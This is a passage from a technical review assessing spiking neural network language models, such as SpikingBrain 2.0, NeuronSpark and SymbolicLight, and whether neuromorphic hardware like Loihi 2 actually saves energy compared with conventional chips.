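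The 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain 1.0 alternated linear attention with attention to the last 4,000 or so tokens, and kept no standard attention at all. It scored only 17.2% on RULER-32k, a test of finding and using information in texts of about 32,000 tokens. For version 2.0, Pan and colleagues used a more careful procedure:

1. **Testing each layer.** They replaced the attention in each of Qwen's 36 layers, one layer at a time, and measured the damage. Changes to the early layers usually did the most harm.
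2. **Replacing the attention.** They gave 26 layers a form of linear attention that splits its memory into sections and updates only the most relevant ones. These layers can also look directly at the last 128 tokens. Nine of the more sensitive layers compare each token with selected blocks of earlier text, and the last layer keeps standard attention.
3. **Distillation.** The changes left the model with a loss above 10, or a perplexity of more than 22,000. Training it on 3 billion tokens to imitate the original Qwen restored most of its knowledge.
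4. **Long texts.** Another 11 billion tokens of training extended its range to texts of 512,000 tokens.
5. **Instructions and reasoning.** The team trained it on 500,000 examples of following instructions and 500,000 of step-by-step reasoning.

The whole process took 4,656 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, or about a week on 32 of them. None of these steps requires spikes, which the model uses to encode its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers).

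### How 37 becomes three spikes

The neurons of SpikingBrain 1.0 are LIF neurons without the leak, which Pan and colleagues dropped to make training simpler and more stable. They also dropped the kind of reset that discards any voltage above the threshold. The fixed threshold had to go because it left many neurons silent and others firing too much. Its replacement depends on the average size of the inputs $x$:

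$$V_{th} = \frac{1}{k}\,\text{mean}(|x|), \qquad s = \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{V_{th}}\right)$$

The constant $k$ sets how finely the neuron divides its range. If the threshold is 0.1, an activation of 3.7 becomes the whole number 37. This step is quantisation, which engineers routinely use to make conventional models smaller and faster. The neuron carries no voltage over from one token to the next, so it lacks the memory that distinguishes an LIF neuron from an ordinary unit.

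The whole number then becomes a series of spikes. In seven binary digits, 37 is 0100101, and each 1 becomes a spike. The table shows what happens when the spikes reach a connection with a weight of 5.

| Value of the time slot | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amount added | 0 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The total is 185, the same as $5 \times 37$. Multiplying by the threshold of 0.1 gives 18.5, the same as $5 \times 3.7$. Negative activations use spikes with a value of −1. For any number of inputs with weights $w_i$ and whole-number activations $s_i$,

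$$\sum_i w_i s_i = \sum_{t=0}^{6} 2^t \sum_i w_i\, b_{i,t}$$

where $b_{i,t}$ is the spike from input $i$ in the slot worth $2^t$. The hardware only has to add weights and double the results, and doubling a binary number just shifts its digits.

This code avoids the problem Dally raised, that a number up to 255 might take 255 spikes. Timing also matters here, unlike in Yao and colleagues' image network, because a spike in the slot worth 32 counts eight times as much as one in the slot worth 4. But the method is binary notation sent one digit at a time, which chip designers call bit-serial arithmetic, and no part of it comes from how a neuron integrates its input.

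The spikes aren't especially rare, either. In version 2.0, 64.31% of the slots are empty. If the binary digits were random, half would be.

### What survived the conversion

Pan and colleagues mainly compare SpikingBrain 2.0 with Qwen3-4B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. However, they converted the instruction-trained version, whose scores appear in an appendix. The table includes both models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K of school-level maths word problems.

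| Test | SpikingBrain 2.0 | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (the model converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.99 | 73.09 | 72.45 |
| GSM8K | 81.20 | 85.22 | 87.95 |
| RULER-32k | 50.87 | 62.28 | 85.62 |
| Average of eight tests | 66.31 | 69.58 | 74.13 |

SpikingBrain kept most of Qwen's general knowledge and arithmetic. The loss on MMLU comes mostly from the new attention mechanism rather than the training data. When the team trained the original Qwen on 200,000 of the same samples, its MMLU score fell only to 71.83, while the converted model had recovered to about 68 after a similar amount of training.

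The loss in long-text retrieval is 35 points, much larger than the 11 points the main comparison suggests. Part of this may be because the conversion weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, which later training partly restored. After that training, SpikingBrain scored 37.0 on LongBench, a broader test of understanding long texts, and Qwen scored 40.0. Linear attention is known to be weak at recalling exact details, so a large loss on RULER and a small one on LongBench is roughly what one would expect.

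SpikingBrain also did worse on difficult reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, its reasoning version solved 7 of the 30 problems (23.33%) and Qwen's solved 22 (73.33%). Yet the two were almost level on MMLU, and SpikingBrain was slightly ahead on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. Pan and colleagues blame a shortage of equally hard problems in their training data. In a further round of distillation, SpikingBrain wrote its own solutions and learned to match the probabilities that Qwen's reasoning model gave to each token, which raised its AIME score to 43.33%. It is unknown whether more training could close the gap, because the team didn't put the original Qwen through the same reasoning training.

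### Which change produced which gain

The headline results for SpikingBrain 2.0 come from different parts of the system, and most of them don't involve spikes.

| Result | Cause | Role of spikes |
|---|---|---|
| First token arrives 10.13 times sooner with 4 million tokens of input | New attention | None; measured with 16-bit numbers on ordinary graphics chips |
| A further speed-up of 1.49 times at that length | 8-bit floating-point numbers | None |
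| 0.69% loss of accuracy | Rounding to 8-bit whole numbers | The spikes carry the same numbers, so they add no error |
| 46.5% less power than an 8-bit baseline at 500 MHz | A circuit that adds weights when spikes arrive | Essential, but only simulated |

The tenfold speed-up applies to very long inputs. With 250,000 tokens of input, SpikingBrain produced its first token 1.84 times as fast as Qwen. In a separate test with 128,000 tokens, it took about 40% longer than Qwen to produce each later token, but it was faster by 512,000 tokens. The hundredfold speed-up advertised for version 1.0 at 4 million tokens was an extrapolation. The largest measured speed-up was 26.5 times, at 1 million tokens.

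The 0.69% loss is a fall from 63.92 to 63.48 in the average score on eight tests. Pan and colleagues measured it in the 8-bit model, and the spike version would give the same answers because it performs the same sums. In version 1.0, the drop was about 2%. These small losses are good evidence that a capable language model can represent its activations as spikes, but they don't show any benefit from doing so.

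Only the power saving depends on the spikes. The team designed a circuit for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a language model, and simulated it alongside a conventional 8-bit circuit. The spiking design took up 70.6% less area and drew 317 milliwatts instead of 593. But the energy used also depends on how long each circuit takes to finish the same job, which the paper doesn't report. The spiking circuit receives each activation one bit at a time, so it may well be slower. If it takes more than about 1.9 times as long ($593/317$), it uses more energy than the conventional one.

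The team's earlier estimate, for version 1.0, was more optimistic. Pan and colleagues combined published figures for the energy of each operation with an average of 1.13 spikes per activation. They concluded that spiking arithmetic would use 97.7% less energy than 16-bit arithmetic, a 43-fold improvement. Changing from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 6.5, and a conventional model could get the same saving. The spikes account for the remaining factor of 6.8, which assumes idealised hardware.

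### How much comes from the brain

Pan and colleagues claim broader inspiration from the brain. They compare linear attention's running memory to human memory, and the selection of a few memory sections to how the hippocampus and cortex control the flow of signals. They also compare the 76-billion-parameter model's "experts", subnetworks that each handle some of the tokens, to specialised brain regions.

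These analogies had little influence on the design. Other teams had developed linear attention and block selection to reduce the computation conventional models need for long texts. The SpikingBrain team chose the kind of attention for each layer by testing different arrangements on MMLU and LongBench, without reference to anatomy. The team measured the model's speed advantage with the spikes switched off, so a conventional language model with the same attention would have the same advantage.

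The model's abilities come overwhelmingly from Qwen. The project made version 1.0 by converting Qwen2.5, which had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. The conversion took only 150 billion more, which the project says is less than 2% of the data used to train a comparable model from scratch. Changing a model's architecture with so little extra training is valuable, but it isn't evidence that brain-like networks learn language from less data.

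### Training from scratch

To find out whether a spiking network can learn language for itself, researchers have to train it from random weights. Tang and colleagues found this hard because, with a fixed threshold, their neurons tended either to fire at almost every token, which made the signal constant, or to stop firing, which left nothing to learn from. They solved this by letting each neuron's leak, gain and threshold depend on the current token, so that a comma and a noun can produce different amounts of firing in the same layer.

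The resulting model, NeuronSpark, has 1.16 billion parameters and was trained on 2.1 billion tokens before the team's rented computing time ran out. It averaged 40.0% on eight tests. Pythia-1B, a conventional model of similar size, averaged 42.0% after training on 300 billion tokens. Tang and colleagues describe NeuronSpark's result as 95% of Pythia's score, but guessing would average about 34%, so NeuronSpark's improvement over guessing was about three-quarters of Pythia's. That is still impressive with less than 1% of the data, although both models scored 23.2% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing.

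After training on 2.1 billion tokens, the same number as NeuronSpark, Pythia averaged only 33.2%. This comparison favours NeuronSpark because the Pythia figure comes from the very beginning of a run planned for 300 billion tokens. The models also trained on different data, and NeuronSpark processes each token in 12 internal steps. Its main layers pass on the neurons' continuous voltages rather than spikes, and a spike affects the output by lowering the voltage when the neuron resets.

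Liu ran a closer comparison between SymbolicLight V1 and a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer. SymbolicLight has 194 million parameters and uses LIF neurons with a real leak, but it also has a continuous pathway running through every layer. After training on 3 billion tokens, its average perplexity over four runs was 8.90. The GPT-2 model, with 201 million parameters, did better on the same data, at 8.27. The 7.7% gap is small but may be an underestimate, since another GPT-2 of similar size reached 6.97 on a different machine, though only a summary of that run survives. Some of the test text may also have been in the training data for both kinds of model. On a graphics card, SymbolicLight generated text at a quarter of GPT-2's speed because its software still does the arithmetic for neurons that haven't fired. Liu also trained a 0.87-billion-parameter version, but without a conventional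 model for comparison.

Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, come closest to isolating the effect of spikes. They trained SpikeGPT-type models of many sizes with four amounts of computation and found the best size for each amount. They did the same for ordinary RWKV models and transformers, using the same data and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. SpikeGPT is a spiking version of RWKV, so the difference between those two designs shows how much performance is lost by using spikes.

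| Training computation (operations) | Transformer loss | RWKV loss | Spiking RWKV loss | Increase in perplexity due to spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{17}$ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 40% |
| $10^{18}$ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 36% |
| $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 30% |
| $10^{19}$ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 25% |

Spiking made the models worse at every scale, but by less as computation increased. Interpolating between the rows, the spiking model needs about 6.5 times as much computation as an ordinary RWKV model for the same performance at $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and about four times as much at $10^{19}$. At the larger scale, it needs about 14 times as much as a transformer, because RWKV was itself less efficient than the transformer in these tests. The best balance between model size and training data was close to that of conventional models, so spiking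 doesn't seem to require a different approach to scaling up.

SymbolicLight's smaller gap probably reflects its continuous pathway. Removing its continuous attention more than doubled its perplexity in a shorter test, although the training set-ups weren't identical. SpikingBrain has an even smaller gap, and its spikes are only another way to write whole numbers. The models that depend least on all-or-nothing signals have lost the least accuracy, but the models differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

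In Saunders and colleagues' results, the extra loss due to spiking shrank by about 0.075 for each tenfold increase in computation, which is the best reason for optimism about training spiking models from scratch. If that trend continued, the extra loss would disappear at around $10^{22}$ operations, a thousand times the computation used in the largest comparison. Four points can't establish such a trend, and the extra loss could level off before then. Saunders and colleagues also trained one larger spiking model, with 2.44 billion parameters and $10^{20}$ operations, and its loss of 2.76 was close to the 2.74 they had predicted. They didn't train a conventional model at that scale, so nobody knows whether the extra loss had kept shrinking.

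## Whether spiking saves energy

Spiking language models need more computation than conventional ones to reach the same performance, so the case for them depends largely on each operation using less energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which supporters attribute partly to spikes. Because a spike is either present or absent, the receiving neuron adds a weight instead of multiplying by it, and a silent neuron requires no computation in the neurons it connects to. If chips could work the same way, networks as large as a brain might become practical to run. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites energy savings of up to three orders of magnitude over conventional networks.

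### Counting additions and multiplications

The usual estimate counts arithmetic operations and multiplies them by a standard energy for each. *STEP* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing spiking transformers, uses the common figures of 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a multiply-and-add and 0.9 for an addition. An ANN performs one multiply-and-add per connection, while an SNN performs one addition per spike. With $T$ time steps and a firing rate of $r$, the energy per connection in picojoules is

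$$E_{ANN} = 4.6, \qquad E_{SNN} = 0.9\,T r$$

If neurons fire in 20% of four time steps, each connection carries 0.8 spikes on average. At 0.9 picojoules per spike, the SNN uses 0.72 picojoules per connection, less than a sixth of the ANN's 4.6. The SNN uses less energy than the ANN as long as each connection carries fewer than $4.6/0.9$, or about 5.1, spikes on average.

These figures are for 32-bit numbers on an old manufacturing process, and engineers who want to save energy seldom run an ANN at that precision. On the same process, an 8-bit multiply-and-add takes about 0.23 picojoules and an 8-bit addition about 0.03. The SNN still uses less energy for arithmetic if it also switches to 8 bits, but at that precision the arithmetic hardly matters, because fetching the weights takes much more energy.

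### Adding the memory

*STEP* puts the energy of reading from a 16-megabyte cache at 3.12 picojoules per bit. Fetching an 8-bit weight therefore takes about 25 picojoules, roughly a hundred times as much as the multiplication that uses it. With fetching included, the ANN in the earlier example uses 25.2 picojoules per connection and the SNN uses 20.0, since it fetches a weight for each of its 0.8 spikes. The SNN saves about a fifth, and it stops saving energy at about one spike per connection instead of five. If half the ANN's activations are zero and its chip skips them, the ANN uses only 12.6 picojoules per connection, less than the SNN.

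ANNs can also fetch a weight once and use it many times, for example at every position in an image. *Sustainable AI* (2025) calls this reuse a major source of their efficiency and concludes that SNNs need very sparse activity and few time steps to compete. In *STEP*'s own comparison, a spiking transformer used slightly less energy on arithmetic than a conventional one with low-precision activations, but more once memory was included.

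Manon Dampfhoffer and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They found that SNNs became competitive when spikes per connection fell below a threshold, which ranged from about 0.15 to 1.4 depending on how well the ANN's hardware reused data and skipped zeros.

The most careful comparison comes from Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, who match each SNN with an ANN of equal precision. A neuron that can fire up to $T$ times has $T+1$ possible outputs, and an ANN needs $b = \lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil$ bits to represent as many. An SNN with 15 time steps therefore corresponds to a 4-bit ANN. Leaving out small costs for each neuron, the energy per connection near the break-even point is

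$$E_{SNN} = T r\,(E_{add} + E_{event} + E_{weight}), \qquad E_{ANN} = d\,E_{mac} + b\,E_{stream} + E_{weight}$$

Here $d$ is the fraction of the ANN's activations that aren't zero, and $E_{mac}$ is the energy of a multiply-and-add. $E_{event}$ is the energy to send one spike across the chip, which Yan and colleagues set at 3 picojoules, based on measurements of Intel's first Loihi chip. Each spike needs its own address and routing, while an ANN can send its activations in a regular stream at 0.25 picojoules per bit. For five time steps, the matching ANN uses 3-bit activations, so sending an activation takes 0.75 picojoules, a quarter of the energy of one spike. The addition itself takes only 0.05 picojoules.

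Over five time steps, the SNN's neurons must fire in fewer than 5.7% of steps on average for the network to use less energy than an ANN in which 80% of activations are zero. This limit is about 0.29 spikes per connection, compared with 5.1 in the arithmetic-only estimate. The threshold depends on the hardware, and it ranged from 3.4% to 10.8% when Yan and colleagues raised or lowered their energy figures by half, one at a time.

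They then measured activity in pairs of trained networks and put it into the model. An SNN with three time steps used 1% less energy than its ANN counterpart on CIFAR-10 but 26% more on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with more categories. A larger SNN for ImageNet used 2.2 times as much as its counterpart, and a spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B, with 15 time steps, used 3.8 times as much. In transformers, both the SNN and the ANN are too active for skipping zeros to help, so the energy ratio is close to $T/b$, which is $15/4$ for the Llama-2 model.

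In the same model, if sending a bit as a spike took no more energy than sending it in a stream, the SNN would use less energy in all 12 of the image-recognition tests that Yan and colleagues examined, instead of one. With a sparser code, in which each value took a single spike whose timing carried the information, the SNN would use less energy in seven of the 12. Yan and colleagues calculated this from existing activity and didn't train networks to use the code, so its effect on accuracy is untested.

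Some estimates are more favourable. *Estimation Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks on neuromorphic hardware* (2023) reports that SNNs were six to eight times as efficient as conventional networks on still, moving and event-camera data, using a measure that doesn't depend on any particular chip. But in Yan and colleagues' result, whether spiking saves energy depends on how much energy it takes to route a spike, which differs between chips, so measurements on real hardware deserve more weight.

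### How a neuromorphic chip works

A graphics chip keeps most of a network's weights in separate memory and repeatedly moves them to its processors. A neuromorphic chip avoids much of this traffic by storing the weights beside the circuits that use them. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has about 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for around 8,000 neurons. The cores exchange messages only when a neuron has a nonzero output, and they synchronize at the end of each time step.

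Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2*, explain that its spikes can also carry whole numbers of up to 24 bits. Many of the chip's best results use these "graded spikes" to send only changes. A neuron with output $x_t$ remembers the last value it communicated, $x_{ref}$, and sends

$$s_t = x_t - x_{ref} \ \text{ if } |x_t - x_{ref}| > \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

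Suppose the threshold $\theta$ is 0.1 and the last value sent was 0.50. If the output rises to 0.53 and then 0.58, the neuron sends nothing. When it reaches 0.65, the neuron sends 0.15, and the receiver adds this to its stored total. Successive frames of video are mostly alike, so few neurons need to send anything. Sending only changes saves energy, but the receiver has to multiply each graded spike by a weight, so the saving doesn't come from replacing multiplications with additions.

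Earlier chips used simpler spikes. IBM's TrueNorth, announced in 2014, had a million neurons and typically drew about 70 milliwatts. Two years later, its designers reported that it classified 1,200 to 2,600 images a second using 25 to 275 milliwatts, with accuracy close to the best at the time on several datasets. This was early evidence that a low-power chip could run useful spiking networks, though only small ones.

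### Measured savings

The measurements in the table come from Shrestha and colleagues; *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025); and *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, and Xylo is a commercial neuromorphic chip for audio.

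| Task | Neuromorphic energy | Baseline energy | Quality (neuromorphic; baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car from video | Loihi 2: 1.26 mJ per frame | Jetson, 8-bit ANN: 5.31 to 13.72 mJ | Squared error 0.035; 0.025 |
| Removing noise from speech | Loihi 2: 28.7 mJ per second of audio | Jetson, 32-bit ANN: 2,143 mJ | 12.50 dB; 11.89 dB (higher is better) |
| Recognising a place from its sounds | Xylo: 0.028 mJ per one-second sample | Arduino microcontroller: 0.934 mJ | 79.9%; 79.6% |
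| Generating text | 24 Loihi 2 chips: 405 mJ per token | Jetson, 16-bit Qwen2-500M: 785 to about 1,200 mJ | 39.6%; 51.1% (average of six tests) |

The steering result depends heavily on whether the measurement includes getting frames onto the chip. When the frames were already stored there, Loihi 2 used only 0.09 mJ per frame, over 150 times less than the Jetson processing one frame at a time. When frames arrived from outside, it used 1.26 mJ, of which computing took only 0.07 mJ. Silent neurons need almost no energy, but the chip still drew power while it waited for frames. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) reports running the same network again with newer software, using 1.31 mJ with outside input and 1.06 mJ without. The figure with outside input was close to the earlier one, but the figure without it was about 12 times higher, probably because Intel's earlier test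 kept the chip busy with thousands of frames a second.

The measured energy saving depends just as much on the choice of baseline. In the speech test, Microsoft's conventional network had five times as many parameters as Intel's and used 32-bit numbers. It also left the Jetson mostly idle, so only 95 of its 2,143 mJ went on computing. Intel's system was still more efficient and removed noise slightly better, but the 75-fold saving combines the effects of a smaller network, lower precision and a chip with low idle power.

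Graphics chips work best on many inputs at once, so tests that supply one input at a time put these chips at a disadvantage. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) reports that grouping recordings of spoken digits cut a Jetson's energy per recording by a factor of up to 20. In another noise-removal test, *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) reports 1.1 mJ per time step on Loihi 2 and 36.5 mJ on a Jetson. The Jetson's figure fell to 3.7 mJ when it processed ten steps together, although it still used 32-bit numbers. However, grouping inputs adds delay, and a hearing aid can't wait long for the next sounds. Testing one input at a time is therefore fair for continuous signals that need an immediate response.

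Loihi 2 is also well suited to learned delays between neurons, which gave SNNs a real advantage in recognizing spoken digits. According to *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025), delays added very little to the chip's energy use but raised a Jetson's about sixfold.

### NeuroBench

Around a hundred researchers created NeuroBench because of differences in baselines and accounting, and Yik and colleagues introduced it in 2025. One part of it measures whole systems, including the energy they use to prepare data. The Xylo result in the table comes from this part. It is among the strongest results for neuromorphic chips because accuracy was equal and the baseline was also a low-power device. But the 33-fold saving covers only the extra energy used during computation, and the researchers compared the Xylo chip alone with the entire Arduino board.

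NeuroBench also includes a mathematical optimisation problem, on which Loihi 2 drew 37 times less power than a desktop processor. Loihi 2 could solve problems four times as large when the time limit was a hundredth of a second or less, but the desktop processor found better solutions when the limit was ten seconds or more.

The other part of NeuroBench counts operations without reference to a chip, and its first results are mixed. In one task, networks predict the movement of a monkey's finger from its brain activity. For one of the two monkeys, the SNN matched the ANN's accuracy with 276 additions per prediction instead of 3,836 multiply-and-adds. But the SNN was less accurate at recognising spoken words, scoring 93.5% to the ANN's 97.1%. It also ran 200 times per recording and needed 73 million additions, while the ANN needed 7.9 million multiply-and-adds. Even counting only the energy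 for arithmetic, the SNN would use an estimated 66 microjoules and the ANN 36.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues ran most of a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2. The model's weights are all −1, 0 or 1, apart from a shared scale, so multiplying by a weight means adding a number, subtracting it or ignoring it. The model keeps a running state of fixed size instead of using attention. The researchers put each of its 24 blocks on a separate chip, so the weights never had to move.

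The researchers first ran one block and estimated that the whole model would use 59 mJ per generated token. When they ran all 24 blocks, they measured 405 mJ, nearly seven times as much. They expect further optimisation to bring the total closer to the estimate. Even at 405 mJ, the system used about half as much energy per token as Qwen2-500M on the Jetson and generated text nearly three times as fast.

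The comparison favours Loihi 2 in several ways. Its model used 8-bit weights, while the Jetson's used 16-bit ones. Much of the work of generating text one token at a time is fetching weights, so lower precision on the Jetson would probably have removed a large part of the difference. The Loihi 2 measurement also left out the layers that convert words to vectors and back, which would need about seven more chips. Loihi 2's model was also much less capable than Qwen. Guessing would average about 33% on the six tests, and the model beat that by roughly a third as much as Qwen did. That gap is mostly due to training, since a transformer trained in a similar way scored only 41.1%.

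The researchers also ran their model on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The H100 used about 10,000 mJ per token to generate text for a single user. When reading a 16,000-token text, it could process the tokens in parallel and used 0.9 mJ per token, compared with 3.7 mJ for Loihi 2. Data centres normally process many users' requests together, so the 10,000 mJ figure is a poor measure of how efficiently they run language models.

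This is good evidence that neuromorphic hardware can run a small language model efficiently, and it is stronger than the evidence from SpikingBrain, whose power saving comes from a simulated circuit. But it only weakly supports the claim that spiking saves energy, because the model's neurons exchange 16-bit numbers. Most of the efficiency comes from using simple weights, a fixed-size memory and keeping the weights in place, all of which conventional chips can do too.

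### Two thousand watts

The largest neuromorphic machines are much bigger than any system in these tests. Intel built Hala Point from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws a maximum of 2,600 watts. SpiNNaker 2, the successor to the Manchester machine, is designed for 5.2 billion neurons. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey has over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* says the machine's builders hope it will be a step toward AGI.

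A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many synapses as Darwin Monkey, whose 2,000 watts Asia Business Outlook calls a meaningful step towards the brain's 20. If power rose in proportion to synapses, a machine with as many as the brain would draw about 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times as much as the brain does. Hala Point's figures give almost the same result. Neuron counts and total power also don't show how much energy a machine needs to complete a task, or how well it performs. Darwin Monkey has reportedly done logical reasoning, mathematics and writing, but the reports don't include scores to compare with those of ordinary chips.

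### Cheaper computation and general intelligence

Energy efficiency alone doesn't make a system more general. A chip that uses a thirtieth of the energy to recognise a bus station from its sounds can still only recognise places. Lower energy use could help indirectly by letting researchers build larger models or train them for longer, as *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) suggests. This fits Sutton's argument, but the savings would help any design that runs well on the new hardware, and several of Loihi 2's best results come from conventional networks adapted to send fewer messages.

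Saunders and colleagues found that a spiking language model needed 14 times as much computation to train as a transformer, so a spiking chip would have to use less than a fourteenth as much energy per operation to save energy in training. The measurements above cover only networks that have finished training. Kudithipudi and colleagues acknowledge that the features of neuromorphic computing are not "a magical solution" and that engineers could reach similar optimisations without copying the brain. They also note that the field has no formal proof of an advantage on an important problem, such as quantum computing has for factoring numbers.

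Some researchers think neuromorphic systems show more promise for learning continuously from sparse data. That ability matters more directly for general intelligence, and low power would be valuable in a robot or phone that learned throughout its life. NeuroBench tests this ability on a small scale by teaching networks 100 new words in ten languages, with five recordings of each word. Averaged over the lessons, the conventional network recognised 79.6% of the new words and the spiking network 57.2%. Yik and colleagues suggest that their spiking network had learned less general features from its original training, possibly because backpropagation through time struggles with long sounds.
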